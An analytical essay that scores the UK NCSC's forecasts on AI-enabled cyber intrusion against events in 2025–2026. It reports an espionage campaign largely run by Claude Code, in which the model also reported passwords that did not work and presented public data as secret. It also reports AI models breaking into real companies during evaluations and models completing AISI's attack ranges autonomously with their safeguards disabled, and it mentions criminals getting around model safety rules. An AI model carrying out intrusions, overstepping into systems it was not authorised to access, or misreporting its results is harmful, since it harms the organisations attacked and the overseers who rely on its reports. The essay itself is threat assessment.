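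The second row corrects a weakness in the 2024 reasoning, which had assumed that sophisticated uses of AI depended on having the data and money to train a model. NCSC-A now expected most attackers to use a model someone else had trained. It also thought that capable open-source models likely made it easier to build similar models and specialised tools. These points are in tension with the first row. If a criminal can download a strong model and adapt it, a rich state's advantage depends on how much better its own model is, and NCSC-A didn't discuss the size of that gap.

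The fourth and fifth rows are linked because skilled criminals work out how to make a commercial model ignore its safety rules, or how to misuse a program that companies buy to test their own defences, and then rent the result to people who could not have done it themselves. NCSC-A judged it highly likely that the spread of such tools would give more states and other groups access to AI-enabled intrusion.

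### The digital divide

The NCSC's press release led with the forecast of a "digital divide". The NCSC was almost certain that a gap would exist between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and "a large proportion" that are more vulnerable. It said this was because there was only a "remote chance", at most about 5%, of universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring called this bleak in *AI and Cybersecurity Under the Spotlight* (2025).

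The premise that there is only a remote chance of universal AI defences by 2027 is less bleak than it sounds, because "universal" would mean that every system had them. It shows that some systems will lack them, but not that a large proportion will.

How quickly a firm installs fixes may also matter more to its security than whether it has access to AI. In the example of the race, the firm that installed fixes within two days was safe without any AI, and a firm with an expensive AI monitoring product could still leave its servers out of date for months.

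Murphy and Stone, apparently working independently, make a stronger case for a divide. They write about "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install fixes slowly. Many of these firms have escaped attack because skilled criminals are scarce and have better targets. If an attack takes £2,000 worth of a criminal's time and brings in £1,500 on average, for example, the criminal leaves the firm alone. If AI does most of the work and the cost falls to £200, that firm and thousands like it become worth attacking. Murphy and Stone add that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough, because exploits will arrive sooner than they do now. They expect many firms to spend more only after they have suffered serious damage.

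Unlike the NCSC's premise, this argument explains why the vulnerable group could be large. It also suggests that the divide already existed and that AI would worsen the consequences of being on the vulnerable side. Murphy and Stone quote a 2024 World Economic Forum report that described the gap between the best and worst prepared organisations as widening "at an alarming rate". The NCSC therefore took little risk in forecasting that there "will" be a divide.

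ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* pointed out that the NCSC had not said which businesses were most likely to be affected. The NCSC's assessment describes a divide between systems, which the press release changed to a divide between organisations. The difference matters to a manufacturer with up-to-date laptops and a 20-year-old machine controller, because it would have systems on both sides.

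### Fully automated attacks

NCSC-A thought it "unlikely to 2027" that anyone would develop "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks". This is the paper's most specific forecast because it concerns a particular kind of event. In most of the others, NCSC-A predicted that something would increase.

"Unlikely" means about 25% to 35%, so NCSC-A gave such attacks roughly a three-in-ten chance, which is high enough to prepare for. But the paper's next sentence, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop", has no probability attached. A reader who remembers only that sentence will think NCSC-A had ruled the attacks out.

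Testing the forecast requires settling what its terms mean. "Fully automated" could mean that a person names a target and an AI system does everything else. Under a stricter reading, the system would also choose the target. Under a looser one, a person could approve a few steps, though it is hard to call that "fully" automated. It is also unclear whether "development" would include an attack that a research team built in a laboratory but nobody used on a victim.

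"Advanced" must exclude simple automated attacks, which already exist. The WannaCry ransomware, for example, spread from machine to machine by itself in 2017 and disrupted hospitals across England. But it did the same thing everywhere, and an advanced attack would presumably have to adapt to what it found. "Advanced" could also refer to the use of zero-days, the quality of the victim's defences, or the attackers' skill. If an AI system broke into a dental practice's computers through a two-year-old flaw and stole the patient records without help, the attack would be fully automated and end-to-end but perhaps not advanced.

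The deadline is unclear as well. ISMS.online took "to 2027" to mean "before 2027", which would end the forecast on 31 December 2026. The NCSC's press release refers to "the next two years", which points to May 2027. The 2024 paper's forecast "to 2025" covered two years from January 2024, so it must have included 2025, and by the same usage the new forecast would run to the end of 2027. The earliest and latest of these dates are a year apart, which is a long time in a field where NCSC-A thought a surprise was likely.

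A testable forecast might be that by 31 December 2027 an AI system, given only a target and an objective, will break into a large organisation's defended network, move through it and copy out data with no further human input. Reliable evidence of this would probably have to come from the company running the model or from the attacker, because victims can rarely tell whether a person or a program typed the commands. One such attack would not prove NCSC-A wrong, because an event with a 30% chance can still happen.

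NCSC-A was much more confident about partial automation. It judged that skilled attackers would almost certainly keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack, such as finding flaws or rapidly changing malware to avoid detection. It thought this mix of human and automated work was highly likely to make attacks harder to spot and track unless defenders developed effective AI of their own.

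### Reactions in 2025

Most commentators welcomed the paper. In *How CISOs Can Stay on the Right Side*, an article for corporate security chiefs, Muncaster (2025) called the 2024 forecasts "pretty accurate", and ISMS.online wrote that many of them had come true. Neither checked the forecasts individually, and both were too generous, because the judgement on who would get sophisticated uses of AI had fared badly.

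The most authoritative endorsement came in October, in an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. It cited the NCSC's headline forecast with "95-100% confidence", but that range is a probability, which British analysts state separately from their confidence. The update also said AI had cut the time available to fix flaws to days, whereas the NCSC had said only that AI would shorten it further. The two agreed on automation, and the update cited the NCSC to support its view that people working with AI were the main near-term threat.

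Companies that sell security products used the paper to argue for more AI in defence. "We need AI to fight AI," Gerald Beuchelt of Acronis told Muncaster. In Electronic Specifier's *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks*, Andy Ward of Absolute Security called the paper a wake-up call and cited his company's finding that 54% of security chiefs felt unprepared for AI-enabled threats. The same article listed a rising risk to democratic processes among the paper's concerns, although NCSC-A had explicitly excluded influence operations.

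The criticism was mild, and none of these commentators disputed a particular forecast. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 came closest to a substantive objection, in remarks about government cyber policy as a whole (Rowe, 2025, *CYBERUK 2025 Manchester comment*). Malik wanted governments to move beyond "self-attested best practices" and analyse data on which behaviours and deterrents reduce attacks in the UK. The 2025 assessment advises organisations to get the fundamentals of security right, but it has no figures on how much that would help against attackers who use AI.

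## Events since May 2025 and the NCSC's revised view

### Automated attacks

The first serious test of the forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 came within six months. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a small number of them.

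Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People picked the targets and built the software that gave Claude its tasks. They stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, such as to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in or to decide which data to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

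This fits the forecast, since people were still choosing and approving. But the percentage doesn't show how hard the remaining work was. One operator could run many break-ins at once if each approval took a few minutes and little skill, but if approvals required years of experience, the shortage of experts would still limit the number of attacks.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally got into real companies' systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

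The strongest evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can attack them without help. One of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network with a planted way in. No model completed it until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose success AISI announced in April 2026. AISI also spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and that the NCSC reviewed its design.

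Two OpenAI models broke through Zero Energy in every run they completed, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for some time. The two successful models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's ranges before.

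Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. A bigger uncertainty is how often the model would succeed against a different network, because all twelve runs were against the same one.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits in full. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection on a live network. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they were in effect starting from a foothold. This matters for the 2025 forecast, which was about "end-to-end" attacks, because a real attack begins with getting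 that foothold.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access, so a criminal with an ordinary account could not simply repeat the test.

That protection may not last long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027, since AISI's work suggests that they trail the best models by four to six months. However, AISI has cautioned that its comparison does not predict whether open models will match the jump in ability that began with Mythos Preview. If they do, NCSC-A's 2025 judgement that only highly capable states could make full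 use of AI in advanced operations will look badly out of date.

### Scoring the automation forecast

Treating "unlikely" as 30%, the middle of its range, gives NCSC-A a Brier score of (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if a fully automated advanced attack happens by the deadline, and (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if none does. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way.

Even a score of 0.49 would not refute the forecast. If a rival had put the chance of the attack at 60%, twice NCSC-A's 30%, a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the rival by two to one. That is only weak evidence against NCSC-A. The evidence would be strong if NCSC-A had made ten separate forecasts at 30% and seven of the events had happened, since that would occur only about 1% of the time if 30% were right.

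Whether the event has already happened depends on what the forecast meant.

| Case | Did people help during the attack? | Was the attack advanced? | Was there a real victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Yes, at a few decision points | Probably | Yes |
| Break-ins during AI companies' tests, summer 2026 | Apparently not | Mostly not | Yes |
| Zero Energy, November 2026 | No | Yes, but with no active defenders | No |

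NCSC-A referred to the "development" of such attacks. If a laboratory demonstration counts, Zero Energy comes very close to fulfilling the forecast, and the main reason for doubt is that the foothold was accidental. None of these cases is enough if the forecast requires an attack on a real organisation. It is too early to judge the forecast wrong, because even the earliest plausible deadline, 31 December 2026, has not passed.

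A forecast made now, with a deadline at the end of 2027, should be well above 30%. That doesn't mean 30% was a bad estimate in May 2025, when no public model could complete even AISI's easier range.

### Finding and exploiting flaws

NCSC-A was almost certain that AI would shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, had measured an average of five days for flaws exploited in 2023, down from 32 days for 2021 and 2022. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, found that about 29% of the flaws newly exploited in 2025 were being used by attackers on or before the day they were published, up from about 24% in 2024.

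VulnCheck's figures move in the direction NCSC-A predicted, but they are weak evidence for its forecast. The forecast was about attackers racing to exploit a flaw before defenders install the fix, and an attacker who exploits a flaw before publication is using a zero-day and isn't in that race. The figures also don't show how much AI contributed to the change.

By mid-2026 the NCSC's parent agency was speaking with more urgency. On 22 June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint warning that advanced AI models would probably increase cyber risk within months rather than years. The agencies said that AI was already making intrusions more efficient and helping attackers identify weaknesses, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

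Four months later, on 3 November, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, launched its annual review and described a surge in the number of flaws that software makers were finding and fixing. Some large providers were fixing hundreds in one update, and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

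The number of published flaws and the number exploited might not rise together, because an attacker needs only one way in and careless organisations already offered plenty. If a criminal group has time to break into ten companies a month and a thousand are running old software, another thousand published flaws will not let it break into more. Exploitation rises when AI makes each break-in cheaper or quicker.

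Three weeks after Horne's speech, the NCSC reported that this was happening. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents in which attackers used agentic frameworks, software that lets an AI model carry out a series of hacking steps by itself. Developers had built these frameworks for companies that test their own defences, but attackers were combining them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

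The two statements can both be true, even though the rise had begun two months before Horne spoke. Horne was comparing exploitation with the surge in newly found flaws, while the later statement was about attacks that used AI. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved in those attacks were new. Its examples included a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs, which are mistakes by the owner and don't appear in any vendor's list of fixes. AI-assisted attacks could also rise while total attacks stayed level, if criminals who used to work by hand had switched to AI. The NCSC did not say how large the rise was.

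The November evidence supports the 2025 forecasts that most groups would use models someone else had trained and that criminals would misuse security-testing tools. So far, it points against NCSC-A's judgement that the mix of human and automated work was highly likely to make attacks harder to spot. The NCSC now describes the frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, but warns that this could change if their developers start to prioritise stealth.

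### The incident counts

The NCSC also publishes a yearly count of the incidents it helped with. Each review covers the twelve months to the end of August.

| Review | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents | Nationally significant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

The number of nationally significant incidents, those in the top three of the NCSC's six severity categories, more than doubled in 2025, while the total number of incidents hardly changed. The next year, the number of nationally significant incidents fell by about 60%. Their share of the total rose from 21% to 48%, then fell to 24%. The NCSC used the same label in 2024 and 2025 and compared the two figures directly, which suggests that the formal definition did not change between those years. Staff could still have applied the categories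 more strictly or more loosely, which would explain such a large swing at least as easily as a single year of unusually damaging attacks.

The NCSC supported fewer incidents in the 2026 period than in the 2024 period, and slightly fewer were nationally significant, even though AI models had become far better at hacking in between. Taken at face value, this fall is evidence against NCSC-A's 2024 and 2025 forecasts that AI would make attacks more frequent and more serious.

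However, the counts are a poor measure of all attacks because they leave out incidents that victims kept quiet about and those too small for the NCSC to get involved in. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports Horne saying in June 2026 that critical infrastructure had faced 200 attacks linked to hostile states in the first five months of the year. That rate would give 480 attacks in a year, more than the review's 337 incidents of every kind, so the two figures must measure different things. Unless we know what qualifies as an attack in Horne's figure, it is hard to say whether either one bears on the forecast.

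The 2026 count also stops at 31 August, just before the "marked rise" began. If AI-assisted attacks are doing serious damage, the 2027 review should show it, although no count can tell us how many incidents would have happened without AI.

### The forecasts to 2028

The NCSC updated its view in two publications in November 2026. Its new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, examines current AI-enabled threats and extends the 2025 paper's horizon by a year. The Annual Review covers the NCSC's work more broadly and contains the forecasts that Horne publicised on 3 November.

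In the Annual Review, the NCSC judged it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. This forecast is more specific than most of the earlier ones because it includes a type of attack and a type of victim. It would still be hard to score, because "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that queries a model while it runs, or any program that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help. Under the second meaning, the NCSC is predicting little more than a ransomware attack on a hospital or a power company, and criminals have carried out such attacks for years.

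As in 2024 and 2025, public accounts changed the wording. The headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC's press release for the review, describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", without giving a probability. The headline of Constantin's (2026) report, in *NCSC annual review*, uses "likely", which is a weaker claim on the yardstick than the NCSC made.

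The Annual Review also predicts that China and Russia will be "routinely" using AI in their cyber operations by 2028. That adds little, since Anthropic had already caught Chinese groups using Claude in two long campaigns. Horne gave a more useful forecast in a June speech, reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. He said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale. The incidents the NCSC described in November suggest that attackers may do so before then.

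The review's forecast of what AI will change is fairly conservative. The NCSC expects people to keep directing attacks. In the chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

Four weeks later, on 1 December, the NCSC took a different tone in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh set out the agency's response. AISI published the Zero Energy results the same day. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now considers any organisation's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. It wants internet-facing systems patched within hours, whereas its 2025 paper expressed concern about timescales of days.

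The two positions are compatible if "directing" means choosing whom to attack and why, since somebody gave the models in Zero Energy their goal. But NCSC-A made a stronger claim in 2025, that skilled attackers would need to "remain in the loop". In Zero Energy, nobody helped after the start and the skill came from the model, so the person who sets the goal may no longer need to be an expert.

The NCSC said that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that such attacks would likely be detectable. It also thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic security standards. The yardstick is meant to prevent such phrases. It has no range for "possible", and a reader can't tell how "perhaps" changes the meaning of "likely". Horne's warning of a "real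 prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents has the same problem. Although speeches and blog posts are not NCSC-A assessments, they reach many more people.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The NCSC has published two answers to this question. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders for now. An attacker's program can detect success because the exploit either works or doesn't, and automated tools do well with such clear signals, which defenders rarely get. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad fix can take down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

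If an attacker's AI makes 100 attempts a day and 1% succeed, the attacker breaks in about once a day. A hospital could not use a defensive AI that makes 100 changes a day with the same 1% causing outages, because it would have an outage about every day.

In the Annual Review, by contrast, the NCSC says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". They own the systems, so they can monitor and change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The NCSC adds that defenders will need investment and clear direction to realise this advantage.

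The two views mostly concern different periods. Chismon described what defenders can safely automate today, while the review described what they could eventually achieve. His argument also explains why the eventual advantage is slow to arrive, since anything that can change a live system can also break it.

Defenders already do better at tasks that don't touch live operations. The government's DROMOS project began as a four-week trial of using AI to find weaknesses in government networks. After officials expanded it, the project found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. The government has also allocated £70 million to a centre that will look for vulnerabilities across the wider economy, and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. Success is clear when a defender finds a flaw, much as it is when an attacker's exploit works,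 but Chismon's objection applies again when someone has to install the fix.
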